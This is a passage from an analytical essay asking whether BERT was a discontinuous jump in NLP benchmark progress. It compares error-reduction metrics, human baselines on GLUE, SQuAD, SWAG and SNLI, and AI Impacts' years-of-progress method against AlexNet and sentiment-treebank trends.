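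### Can the metric create the jump?

So far, changing the measure has made BERT's step more or less prominent. A more radical view is that the metric can produce the jump by itself, an idea that comes from a dispute about what happens as large language models grow. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which larger models have and smaller ones lack. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the apparent jumps came from metrics whose scores change abruptly.

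The standard example is exact match, which gives credit only for a completely correct answer. Suppose an answer has ten words and a model gets each word right with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is 80 per cent, 11 per cent of its answers are completely correct. The share rises to 35 per cent when the probability is 90 per cent, to 60 per cent at 95, and to 90 per cent at 99. Steady improvement on single words looks like a sudden new ability when the benchmark counts only completely correct answers.

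A single threshold can have an even stronger effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hidden score that rises smoothly with the logarithm of model size, and a benchmark that records success only when the score is above a fixed value, so the recorded result jumps from 0 to 1. Zhao adds that a benchmark with both easy and hard questions can also be misleading. If results on the two groups move in opposite directions for a while, the average stays flat and then seems to rise suddenly.

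If the metric were the whole explanation, the jumps should disappear under a smoother metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training more than 30 language models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same collection of text. It compared the models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, rather than by size. On eight of twelve tasks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two sets of mathematical word problems), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise.

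Du and colleagues then rescored the exam questions with two continuous metrics. The threshold remained when they used the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The other metric was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. Before the threshold, the Brier score improved but did not fall below 0.75, which a model can get without knowing anything by giving each of four options a probability of 25 per cent. On this account, the early improvement came from less confident guessing, not from knowing more of the answers. The result is good evidence against the claim that metrics explain every case, although Du and colleagues did not repeat the check on the mathematical problems.

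In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. They cite work from 2024 to 2026 that found sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the losses on single examples and inside the networks themselves. They also describe cases where a model's behaviour does not match the changes inside it. When small networks learn modular arithmetic (arithmetic on a clock face), accuracy on new problems can stay near chance for a long time and then rise sharply, even though the mechanism behind it has been forming gradually. They consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes inside a model. Zhao likewise attributes many reported jumps partly to metrics or mixtures of tasks, and some to real transitions.

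Neither side's result about emergent abilities settles whether BERT was a jump, because that dispute is about model scale or progress within one training run, while the question about BERT is about calendar time. Du and colleagues held the design and the data fixed and varied the model's size and the amount of training. Between ELMo and BERT, developers changed the design, the training task, the data and the size together. A sharp threshold in scale need not produce a jump from one year to the next, because developers may approach it slowly, and a better idea can produce a jump without any such threshold.

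The test that carries over is whether a claimed jump still appears under a different metric. For most results from 2018, nobody can run the full test, because the published scores do not include the probabilities that the models gave to each answer. Two partial checks are possible.

SQuAD can be used to check whether a strict metric inflated BERT's gain, because Devlin and colleagues report both exact match and F1, which gives partial credit. If it had, the gain should be larger in exact match. On SQuAD 1.1, BERT's ensemble instead removed more of the shortfall from 100 in F1 (18 per cent) than in exact match (10 per cent, from 86.0 to 87.4). On SQuAD 2.0, the reductions were 23 per cent in F1 and 21 per cent in exact match.

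The other check uses a series of BERT models that Devlin and colleagues trained to study the effect of size. As the models grew from 3 layers to 24, they became steadily better at predicting hidden words, and their accuracy on the MultiNLI development set rose as well: 77.9, 80.6, 81.9, 84.4, 85.7 and 86.6. Their sentiment and paraphrase scores also rose at every step, with no sign of a threshold in this range. BERT's lead over earlier systems therefore does not seem to come from a metric that jumps abruptly, although how large the lead looks on a chart still depends on whether the chart shows points gained or the share of errors removed.

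### Errors that no system can remove

The main weakness of relative error reduction is that it treats every error as removable. Some benchmark labels are wrong, and reasonable people disagree about others. For example, given the made-up pair "A man tunes a guitar on a stage" and "The man is a musician", one annotator may say that the second sentence must be true, and another that it only might be. Whichever label is official, a system that gives the other answer is marked wrong without having misunderstood anything.

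Such disagreements occur even among experts. Wang and colleagues asked six NLP researchers to label 50 sentence pairs, each in both directions, from a diagnostic set separate from the main GLUE tasks. The researchers' average score against the official labels was 0.80 on a variant of the Matthews correlation, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues chose the pairs for their difficult grammar and logic, so the score does not carry over to the main tasks, but it shows that careful readers can disagree with an answer key quite often.

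If a share of the marks is out of reach, it puts a floor under the error rate. The fair denominator is then the shortfall minus the floor:

(new score − old score) / (100 − floor − old score)

Correcting for unreachable points changes late gains much more than early ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 4 points on SQuAD 1.1 are out of reach. The error reduction from the first neural network in 2016 rises from 39 to 43 per cent, while BERT's rises from 18 to 35 per cent because only 4.3 removable points were left before it. Dividing by the whole shortfall therefore understates late gains, though less than counting points does.

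With an assumed floor of 8 points on GLUE, the error reduction is 21 per cent for ELMo, 13 for GPT, 40 for BERT and 30 for MT-DNN. The floor puts BERT further ahead of the systems before it, which supports the jump reading. But it also brings MT-DNN closer to BERT, which makes BERT look more like one step in a fast series. The answer therefore depends on the size of the floor, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

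A system can also get below this floor if annotators keep making the same mistake, because it can learn the mistake from the training examples and gain marks for repeating it. It can't learn random slips. On QQP, BERT removed only 6 per cent of the shortfall. Much of the rest may be out of reach, since people can easily disagree about whether two questions mean the same. The figure may also be low because QQP's test set has a different balance of labels from its training set, as Wang and colleagues note. A count of the bad labels would separate these explanations. Without one, researchers usually measure the shortfall from the human score on the same test instead of from 100.

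## Measuring the gap to human performance

BERT's GLUE score of 80.5 is 19.5 points below a perfect score, but only 6.6 points below 87.1, the score that Nangia and Bowman measured for people in 2019. Some of the official answers are wrong or debatable, so a human score may be a more realistic target than 100. There are two ways to express a gain as progress towards it:

original-gap share = (new score − old score) / (human score − starting score)

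remaining-gap share = (new score − old score) / (human score − old score)

The original gap is the difference between human performance and the score of a fixed early system. On GLUE, it is 28.2 points if we start from averaged GloVe vectors, which scored 58.9. The remaining gap is the difference between human performance and the previous best score, so it shrinks with each improvement.

| System | Points gained | Gap before the step | Share of the original gap | Share of the remaining gap |
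|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM on GloVe vectors | 5.0 | 28.2 | 18% | 18% |
| CoVe | 0.1 | 23.2 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| ELMo | 6.0 | 23.1 | 21% | 26% |
| GPT | 2.8 | 17.1 | 10% | 16% |
| BERT | 7.7 | 14.3 | 27% | 54% |
| MT-DNN | 3.4 | 6.6 | 12% | 52% |

The original-gap share divides every gain by the same 28.2 points, so the gains keep their relative sizes and a staircase in points remains a staircase. BERT's step is still 1.3 times the size of ELMo's, and a different starting score or human score would not change that ratio.

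The remaining-gap share is relative error reduction with the human score in place of 100, and it does change the shape of progress. BERT's step becomes twice as large as ELMo's and more than three times as large as GPT's. But MT-DNN closes almost as much of the remaining gap by gaining 3.4 points as BERT does by gaining 7.7. The leading system of early July 2019 then gained another 4.5 points when only 3.2 points remained to the human score, a share of 141 per cent.

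On this measure, BERT stands out from earlier systems but not from later ones. The later steps are large partly because the measure divides each gain by the remaining gap, so the first system to reach the human score always closes 100 per cent of that gap, even if it gains only a tenth of a point.

### The same gain on different charts

Published charts of progress towards human scores tend to use the original gap. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) plotted popular benchmarks together, with the initial result on each at −1 and the human score at 0. It used the chart to argue that systems had once taken decades to pass the human score on a benchmark but by then often took only a few years.

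*Plotting Progress in AI* (2023), a post by Kiela and three colleagues for the company Contextual AI, updated the chart and gave the formula. The formula starts from the best baseline in the paper that introduced the benchmark. For GLUE, that is the ELMo system, whose score of 70.0 was 17.1 points below human performance. On the resulting scale, GPT is at −0.84, BERT at −0.39, MT-DNN at −0.19 and the July 2019 leader at +0.08.

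BERT's 7.7 points are 45 per cent of that gap, but only 27 per cent of the gap measured from GloVe vectors. In the SuperGLUE paper, Wang and colleagues charted GLUE scores as a fraction of the human score, which makes BERT's step only 9 per cent. A steep line on a chart like Kiela's can therefore mean that progress was fast, or just that the benchmark's designers already had a strong baseline.

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) discusses the same difficulty in choosing a floor, which could be 0 or the score from guessing. The remaining-gap share avoids this problem because its formula has no starting score, but it depends more on the human score.

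Kiela and colleagues warned that systems above the zero line on these charts beat people only by the narrow criteria of one test. They cited models that could score over 90 per cent on SNLI and MultiNLI but no more than 50 per cent on later rounds of a test that people had written to fool such models.

### Where the 87.1 comes from

GLUE had no overall human score when BERT came out in October 2018. According to Quanta Magazine, Bowman and a PhD student added one in February 2019. So nobody could have calculated when BERT came out that it had closed 54 per cent of the remaining gap. That doesn't make the figure wrong, but it can't be the reason people were surprised at the time.

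Nangia and Bowman paid crowdworkers about $17 an hour for the main work. For each task, a worker read short instructions and practised on 20 examples. Workers needed 65 per cent to continue, but they could change their answers after seeing the correct ones, so the threshold tested effort more than skill. Nangia and Bowman then drew 500 random items from each test set (145 for WNLI, the small pronoun task), collected answers from five workers per item and took the majority answer, except on the sentence-similarity task, where they averaged the five ratings.

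Nangia and Bowman call their human score on GLUE conservative because the workers had so little training. BERT came close to that score after training on far more examples, as many as 393,000 per task. When Nangia and Bowman limited it to 5,000 per task, its GLUE score fell from 80.5 to 75.8. With 500, it fell to 68.5, 18.6 points below the human score.

The baseline is generous in one respect, because it reflects the majority answer of five workers. If each worker answered 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right 94 per cent of the time. Real workers share misunderstandings, so the actual benefit is smaller, but a typical single worker would probably score below 87.1.

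The figure also has a sampling error, because different items would have given a slightly different score. For an accuracy of 90 on 500 items, the standard error is 1.3 points, and it is larger for F1 and the Matthews correlation. Averaging nine tasks reduces the error to about half a point, so these workers could plausibly have scored 86 or 88 on the full test.

A two-point difference in the human score is enough to change which step is larger. With a human score of 86, BERT closes 58 per cent of the remaining gap, and MT-DNN then closes 62 per cent of what is left. With a score of 88, the figures are 51 and 45 per cent. The two steps are equal at a score of about 86.6, so we can't tell from the data which was larger on this measure.

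### When all five workers agreed

Nangia and Bowman also scored people and BERT on only those items where all five workers gave the same answer. The human score rose from 87.1 to 93.7, while BERT's rose from 80.5 to 83.5. The gap widened from 6.6 to 10.2 points. (Their text gives the increase as 3.1 points, but the scores in their table give 3.6.)

Keeping only the items on which all annotators agreed removes two kinds of item, those that the instructions didn't cover clearly and those that people found hard even though they understood the task. Nangia and Bowman argue that only the second kind should be hard for BERT, since it could learn the unwritten rules from its training examples. If people's scores rise much more than BERT's on the remaining items, unclear instructions probably lowered the human scores. The two paraphrase tasks fit this pattern. On MRPC, which uses news sentences,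 people went from 3.0 F1 points behind BERT to 0.9 ahead. On QQP, which uses questions from Quora, they went from 12.6 points behind to 3.9 behind.

However, the filter also favours people, because it uses the workers' own answers to choose the items. It drops questions on which the workers disagreed, including many that they got wrong, but keeps questions that only BERT got wrong. In the example of five workers who are each right 80 per cent of the time, the majority's accuracy rises from 94 to 99.9 per cent on the unanimous items. Every question in that example is equally hard, and a model whose mistakes were unrelated to the workers' would score no higher on the unanimous items.

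Part of the increase in the gap from 6.6 to 10.2 points probably reflects poor instructions, and part is a selection effect. We can't separate the two using these scores, so 10.2 points is not a corrected version of the original gap. A fairer test would have one group of people choose the clear items and another answer them. The comparison also has no score for GPT, so we can't calculate what share of the remaining gap BERT closed on the unanimous items.

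### Crowdworkers or linguists

CoLA, the grammaticality task, has two human scores. Crowdworkers, who judged whether a sentence sounded as if a native speaker had said it, scored 66.4. The paper that introduced CoLA had earlier reported 71.3 for the majority answers of five linguistics PhD students on 200 sentences.

BERT raised the best score from GPT's 45.4 to 60.5, a gain of 15.1 points. This closed 72 per cent of the remaining gap to the crowdworkers (15.1 / 21.0) but 58 per cent of the gap to the linguists (15.1 / 25.9). MT-DNN gained another 4.9 points, closing 83 per cent of the gap BERT had left to the crowdworkers but only 45 per cent of the gap to the linguists. MT-DNN therefore closed a larger share of the remaining gap than BERT when measured against the crowdworkers, but a smaller share when measured against the linguists.

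Both standards are reasonable. The crowdworkers' score estimates what ordinary speakers achieve with brief instructions, and the linguists' score estimates what trained readers achieve on sentences that mostly come from linguistics publications. The 4.9-point difference may also be partly due to chance, since both samples were small.

### Tasks where BERT is ahead of people

BERT scores above the human baseline on three GLUE tasks. The table compares BERT's scores with the best earlier score on each task, using results from Devlin and colleagues.

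| GLUE task | Best earlier score | BERT | People | Share of the remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 82.1 | 86.7 | 92.0 | 46% |
| Sentiment | 93.2 | 94.9 | 97.8 | 37% |
| CoLA | 45.4 | 60.5 | 66.4 | 72% |
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 81.0 | 86.5 | 92.6 | 47% |
| RTE (small inference task) | 61.7 | 70.1 | 93.6 | 26% |
| QNLI (does the sentence hold the answer?) | 87.4 | 92.7 | 91.2 | 139% |
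| MRPC (F1) | 86.0 | 89.3 | 86.3 | 1,100% |
| QQP (F1) | 70.3 | 72.1 | 59.5 | none left |

The share is informative on the first five tasks but not on the last three. On MRPC, the best earlier system was only 0.3 points below people, so BERT's ordinary gain of 3.3 points counts as 1,100 per cent of the gap. On QQP, earlier systems were already 10.8 points above people, so the formula would give −17 per cent even though BERT improved the score.

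A score above the human baseline on QQP doesn't show that BERT understands questions better than people do. Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write short instructions that matched the official labels. In their sample, questions about preparing for a job interview and preparing for a first job interview are labelled as the same, but questions about charging a 10,000 mAh power bank and a 13,000 mAh one are not. BERT could learn how the labels were assigned from 364,000 labelled pairs, while the workers who set the human baseline had 20 labelled pairs to learn from.

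These results also distort the GLUE average, where scoring above people on one task offsets scoring below them on another. WNLI and RTE, the two tasks with the least training data, account for about 6.0 points of the 6.6-point gap between BERT and people. On the other seven tasks, people average 84.9 and BERT averages 84.2.

BERT and MT-DNN did no better on WNLI, a set of 145 questions about pronouns, than always giving the more common answer. If we leave out only WNLI, the averages are 75.2 for GPT, 82.4 for BERT, 86.2 for MT-DNN and 85.9 for people. BERT then closes 67 per cent of the gap between GPT and people, rather than 54 per cent. MT-DNN is about level with people, though its score benefits from a revised QNLI test set, on which BERT also scored higher. Whether people still led on GLUE in May 2019 therefore depends on whether WNLI is counted.

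### Human scores on SWAG, SQuAD and SNLI

The human scores for the other benchmarks came from different procedures, and some of them never served as baselines when they were first published.

| Benchmark | Human score | How researchers obtained it | BERT's share of the remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 85.0 | One expert, 100 questions | 119% |
| SWAG | 88.0 | Five annotators combined, 100 questions | 83% |
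| SQuAD 1.1 | 91.2 F1 | One worker's answer compared with the others' | none left |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 89.5 F1 | Majority of about five answers per question | 44% |
| SNLI | 89.0 | One annotator's label compared with the consensus | none left |

On SWAG, a test of choosing what happens next, the human scores are very uncertain because they come from only 100 questions. The standard error is about 3.6 points for the expert and 3.2 for the combined annotators, which gives 95 per cent intervals of about 78 to 92 and 82 to 94. BERT's 86.3 lies well inside both intervals, so these data don't show whether BERT was better or worse than either human score.

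SWAG is also where measuring the share of the remaining gap closed changes which step ranks as larger. GPT's gain over the ELMo system was larger than BERT's gain over GPT in points, relative error reduction and log-odds. But with a human score of 88.0, GPT closed 65 per cent of the gap left by the ELMo system, while BERT closed 83 per cent of the gap left by GPT. By this measure, BERT's step is larger for any human score between GPT's 78.0 and about 92.9, and smaller above that. The interval for the combined annotators' score extends to 94, so the reversal is uncertain.

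For the SQuAD 1.1 reading test, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues reported a human F1 of 86.8 in 2016, while the leaderboard that Devlin and colleagues copied in December 2018 listed 91.2. Extra reference answers may explain some of the difference, because each answer is scored against the reference it matches best, so adding references cannot lower its score. The choice of human score matters for ELMo, whose 1.4-point gain over the best earlier single system closed 58 per cent of the remaining gap to 86.8 but 21 per cent of the gap to 91.2. It does not matter for BERT, because the best earlier ensemble, at 91.7, had already passed both human scores.

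Even the human score of 91.2 on SQuAD 1.1 is probably too low. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, point out that it compares one arbitrary worker's answers with the others'. If one worker marks "the monsoon" and another marks "monsoon winds", the first loses points although both understood the passage. For SQuAD 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions, the organisers used a majority vote instead. The human exact-match score rose from 82.3 to 86.9, even though the test was designed to be harder.

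SNLI, the inference test based on photo captions, never had a comparable human test. In the SNLI paper, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues instead reported that an individual annotator's label matched the consensus 89.0 per cent of the time and the label intended by the sentence's author 85.8 per cent of the time. The first figure is higher partly because the annotator's own vote counts towards the consensus. The best SNLI systems were above 85.8 by 2016, and GPT passed 89.0 in June 2018, so no gap remained by either measure for BERT to close.

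SQuAD 2.0 is the clearest of the five cases. Humans scored well above the best earlier system, and BERT closed 44 per cent of the gap in F1 and 43 per cent in exact match. This supports the view that BERT's step there was large, although there is no long series of steps to compare it with.

### Are the human scores too low?

Declerck and colleagues argue that many published human baselines put people at a disadvantage. They examined SQuAD and SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE. On most SuperGLUE tasks, people answered only a sample of the questions given to systems, in one case 3 per cent. Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and low pay may have made some workers careless. Some baselines used a majority vote and others an average of individual scores. Developers could train systems on thousands of examples with the same quirks as the test, while people had to guess what the organisers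 meant.

Some of these objections are stronger than others. A random sample of questions makes the human score less precise but doesn't systematically lower it. The point about pay is plausible, but Declerck and colleagues did not test whether better-paid workers score higher. Their best evidence concerns the answer keys. They asked 25 people at a language technology conference whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and for three of six pairs the majority disagreed with the official answer. Six pairs are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they show how a careful person can lose points by disagreeing with the answer key.

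Declerck and colleagues conclude that there is no real evidence for superhuman language understanding. They concede that the opposite claim, that people are still better than systems, would also need evidence from fairer tests.

If human scores are too low, remaining gaps are too small and recent gains look too impressive. Suppose well-trained and well-paid people would score 92 on GLUE. The share of the remaining gap that ELMo closed would fall from 26 to 21 per cent, BERT's from 54 to 40 and MT-DNN's from 52 to 30. BERT's lead over ELMo would shrink, but its lead over MT-DNN would grow from 2 to 10 percentage points. A higher human score therefore only partly supports the staircase reading, because it makes BERT's step smaller but easier to tell apart from the steps that followed.

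A low human baseline suits the question Nangia and Bowman asked, which was whether GLUE still had room for improvement. If a system loses to workers with 20 practice examples, there is certainly room, and a better human score would only strengthen that conclusion. But a low baseline is not enough to show that systems have caught up with humans, because a system that beats briefly trained workers may still lose to experts. In the SuperGLUE paper, Wang and colleagues respected this limit by writing that systems had passed "non-expert" humans.

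Nangia and Bowman also used one procedure to measure human performance on all nine GLUE tasks, which at least makes the average meaningful. Before 2019, the tasks had separate human figures from unrelated procedures, or none at all. For the datasets that make up RTE alone, agreement between annotators ranged from 80 to 97 per cent.

Wang and colleagues modelled the new human baselines for SuperGLUE on this procedure. People scored 89.8 on SuperGLUE and BERT scored 69.0, a gap of 20.8 points, compared with 6.6 on GLUE. Only the tasks had changed, so the gap to human performance depends on the choice of tasks as much as on the choice of people.

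### Guidance from 2025 and 2026

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers who report a human score to also state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, and how the human test differed from the AI test. Nangia and Bowman would meet much of this standard, since they described their participants' recruitment, training, pay and instructions. Devlin and colleagues report the human SWAG score in their table with little more than the word "expert" and a sample size.

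*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends testing a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. People and systems should get the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. Evaluators would then report the percentage of people the system outperforms, with the uncertainty, instead of the system's distance from the human average. A system could score above the median person but below the top 10% of people.

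GLUE in 2018 could not have met the condition that models and people see the same number of examples, because fine-tuning needs far more than a person would read. The closest comparison is BERT's score of 68.5 with 500 examples per task, which is still 25 times as many as the workers practised on.

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object that the meaning of "human level" depends on the benchmark and on whoever happened to take it, often students, colleagues or crowdworkers. They propose giving each question a level of −log(p), where p is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly. In base 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2.

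Romero and colleagues use a language model to extrapolate from the groups that took a test to the whole world's population. In principle, this makes the scale comparable across benchmarks, but it replaces a small human sample with a model's estimate.

Another approach doesn't use human performance. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the differences between the top models' scores are small compared with the statistical uncertainty. LiveBench, a general test of language models, has a saturation index of 0.99 (higher means more saturated), although the scores are only around 79 per cent. A benchmark can therefore stop separating the leading systems well before they reach a perfect score. The index is useful for deciding when to replace a test, but it doesn't measure how large any one advance was.

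For BERT, the most useful missing figure is the spread of individual human scores. The published baselines give only a majority vote, one expert's result or an average level of agreement. The spread would show what percentage of people GPT outscored in June 2018 and BERT outscored in October, and so how far up the human range the 7.7-point gain went.

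## Converting a gain into years of earlier progress

Points, relative error reductions and gaps to human performance all leave out how fast scores were already rising. The years-of-progress equivalent accounts for that pace by expressing a gain as the number of years the earlier trend would have taken to produce it.

### How AI Impacts measures a discontinuity

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, used this unit to look for abrupt progress in the history of technology. Its researchers wanted to know how common abrupt progress had been, as a guide to whether AI might advance that way too. The procedure in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* comes down to five steps:

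1. Choose a metric and collect the record value at each date.
2. Decide whether the earlier trend was linear or exponential, and when it started.
3. Divide the progress between the first and last points of that trend by the years between them. This is the earlier yearly rate.
4. Divide the new gain by that rate. This is the years-of-progress equivalent.
5. Subtract the years that passed since the previous record. What remains is the discontinuity.

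AI Impacts gives the example of a metric that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention now raises it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the five years it took leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. By the same calculation, a century of stagnation followed by a sudden gain equal to a century of progress counts as no discontinuity.

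AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it equals at least ten years of earlier progress and large if it equals at least a hundred. A record needs at least two earlier points to provide a trend for comparison. A researcher also judges whether the discontinuity is robust, meaning that the new point clearly departs from an established trend. If the earlier points are few or erratic, a new point that falls off the trend is not very surprising, and the discontinuity does not count as robust.

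Some technologies pass these thresholds easily. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated substantially in 2020). The investigation found substantial discontinuities in 20 of the 38 trends it examined, although it had selected trends that looked likely to contain them. The ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 contained none.

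The number of years can depend heavily on which curve is used for the earlier trend. The Great Eastern, a steamship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, puts it about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing linearly or exponentially. But a steeper curve better fits the sizes of British warships, which stand in for missing data on ships in general, and on that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

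### AlexNet

The closest precedent for BERT is AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 and that many people regard as the start of modern deep learning. The contest's best error rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 25.8 in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to 16.4 the next year.

Raw error had been falling by 2.4 percentage points a year before AlexNet cut it by 9.4 points, which is 3.9 years of progress at the earlier rate. One year had passed, so the discontinuity is about 3 years. The same calculation gives 4 years with the logarithm of the error rate and 6 years with its inverse (1 divided by the error rate). AI Impacts reports all three results in *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. It considers raw error the least plausible choice because it expects going from 50 to 49 per cent to be easier than going from 2 to 1 per cent.

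None of the three reaches ten years, so AlexNet does not count as a substantial discontinuity. This is only weak evidence that it was an ordinary advance, because the contest had run for just two years before AlexNet, and two results can fit a straight line, an exponential curve or almost any other trend. If the 2011 winner's error rate had been one point lower, the earlier rate of progress would have been 3.4 points a year, and the discontinuity in raw error would have shrunk from 3 years to about 1.5.

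### BERT on GLUE

AI Impacts did not study BERT, so the figures below are new calculations that apply its method to the published GLUE scores. They date averaged GloVe vectors (58.9) to October 2014, ELMo (70.0) to February 2018, GPT (72.8) to June 2018 and BERT (80.5) to October 2018. In points, the calculation is:

earlier rate = (72.8 − 58.9) / 3.67 years = 3.8 points per year

years-of-progress equivalent = 7.7 / 3.8 = 2.0 years

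discontinuity = 2.0 − 0.33 = 1.7 years

If the trend starts with ELMo, the result is much smaller. From ELMo to GPT, the score rose by 2.8 points in four months, or 8.4 points a year. At that rate, BERT's gain equals 0.9 years of progress, so BERT was 0.6 years ahead of the trend.

Of the other two metrics, the log shortfall uses the distance to 100, and the log gap uses the distance to the human score of 87.1. For the log shortfall, the yearly rate since 2014 is ln(41.1 / 27.2) / 3.67 = 0.113, and BERT's gain is ln(27.2 / 19.5) = 0.333. For the log gap, the rate is ln(28.2 / 14.3) / 3.67 = 0.185, and the gain is ln(14.3 / 6.6) = 0.773.

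| Metric | Years of progress, trend since 2014 | Years ahead, trend since 2014 | Years ahead, trend since ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Log shortfall from 100 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Log gap to 87.1 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 1.1 |

The starting year matters more than the metric here. Changing the metric roughly doubles the result, while moving the start from 2014 to 2018 cuts it by at least about two thirds.

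Four months is a very short period for estimating a yearly rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates how quickly AI systems come to need less computation, warns that a careless calculation could turn a fivefold improvement within one month into an improvement by a factor of 5^12 per year. But the trend since 2014 averages over more than three years in which GLUE scores rose slowly and a few months in which they rose fast. AI Impacts switches to a new, faster trend only after two unusually fast steps in a row. ELMo and GPT were arguably two such steps, which would favour the smaller figures.

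All of these results are far below ten years, but measured in points, no score could have reached that threshold. At 3.8 points a year, even a perfect score of 100 in October 2018 would have been only 6.8 years ahead of the trend. In log shortfall, a system would have needed a score of about 91.5, well above the human score, to be ten years ahead. The ten-year threshold suits metrics such as explosive power, which have no ceiling and a long history. AlexNet is a better comparison. BERT's gain was worth 1.7 years in raw score, against 3 for AlexNet, and 2.6 years on the log scale, against 4 for AlexNet.

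### Was BERT further ahead than the other steps?

The same method can rank the steps on GLUE. InferSent, a network from May 2017 that turns a sentence into a single vector, can provide the third earlier date needed to measure ELMo's step. Wang and colleagues gave InferSent a score of 63.9. This table measures each step against the trend from October 2014 to the system before it.

| System | Years ahead, points | Years ahead, log shortfall |
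|---|---|---|
| ELMo, Feb 2018 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| GPT, June 2018 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| BERT, Oct 2018 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| MT-DNN, May 2019 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Leading system, July 2019 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

ELMo was further ahead of its trend than BERT was, even though it gained fewer points. GLUE scores had risen by only 1.9 points a year before ELMo, so its 6.1-point gain equaled more than three years of earlier progress. ELMo and GPT then raised the average pace to 3.8 points a year, so each point BERT gained equaled half as much time.

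ELMo's lead depends on which ELMo system represents it. With the score of 66.4 from separate training on each task, ELMo was only 0.5 years ahead in points, but GPT was then 2.5 years ahead because its gain was measured from a lower score. With either ELMo system, one of the two steps before BERT was further ahead than BERT. This is good evidence for the staircase reading, although the method makes it harder for a fast step to stand out when it follows another fast step. Measured against the pace before ELMo, BERT would have been 3.6 years ahead.

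### Scores from 2018 with dates from 2014

The first score, 58.9, is the weakest number in these calculations. GloVe vectors date from 2014, but the score also depends on the classifiers that Wang and colleagues trained for each task in 2018. Several of the training sets did not exist in 2014, including those for MultiNLI, the grammaticality task CoLA and the question-answering task made from SQuAD.

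Without that data, a real system from 2014 might have scored lower. It might also have scored higher, because researchers would have tried to design the best system they could for each task, and averaging word vectors ignores even word order. BERT was 1.3 years ahead in points if the true starting score was 55, and 2.3 years ahead if it was 62.

If AI Impacts knows only that some progress happened between 2010 and 2015, it cautiously records that progress in 2015. Applying the same rule here would date all the older systems to April 2018, when GLUE appeared. The earlier trend would then run from 70.0 in April to 72.8 in June, and BERT would be about six weeks ahead of that trend. This result mainly reflects how little history GLUE has.

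### A series with real dates: the sentiment treebank

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank does not have this problem. It is the only series in the score table that goes back to 2013, and researchers published the scores at the time. The first system, a Recursive Neural Tensor Network, combined word vectors step by step, following the grammatical structure of the sentence. *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2017) lists its accuracy on the two-way version as 85.4. A later system of this type reached 88.0 in 2015, according to *Cooperative Learning of Disjoint Syntax and Semantics* (2019).

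The next large gains came from pretraining. In April 2017, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* raised the record from 90.2, set by an ensemble of 30 models, to 91.8. It used an LSTM, a type of network with a memory that ELMo also uses, which had learned to generate Amazon product reviews. The next record in NLP-progress' *Sentiment analysis*, a public list of records, is 93.2, set later in 2017 by another LSTM pretrained on reviews. OpenAI's *Block Sparse GPU Kernels* explains that setting most of this network's connections to zero allowed it to be about five times as wide without adding parameters.

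BERT's 94.9 came ten months (0.83 years) after that record. From October 2013 to December 2017, accuracy rose by 7.8 points in 4.17 years, or 1.9 points a year. At that rate, BERT's 1.7-point gain would have taken 0.9 years, so BERT was less than 0.1 years ahead of the earlier trend. Measured in log error, the earlier rate was ln(14.6 / 6.8) / 4.17 = 0.183 a year. BERT's gain of ln(6.8 / 5.1) = 0.288 would have taken 1.6 years at that rate, which puts it 0.7 years ahead.

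| Date | System | Accuracy | Years ahead, points | Years ahead, log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2017 | LSTM pretrained on reviews | 91.8 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Dec 2017 | Wider LSTM with mostly zero connections | 93.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Oct 2018 | BERT | 94.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

BERT arrived at about the time expected from the earlier rate of progress, and the LSTM of April 2017 was further ahead of that rate on both metrics. Of all the year calculations, this one gives the strongest evidence against a jump, because every score in it has a real date.

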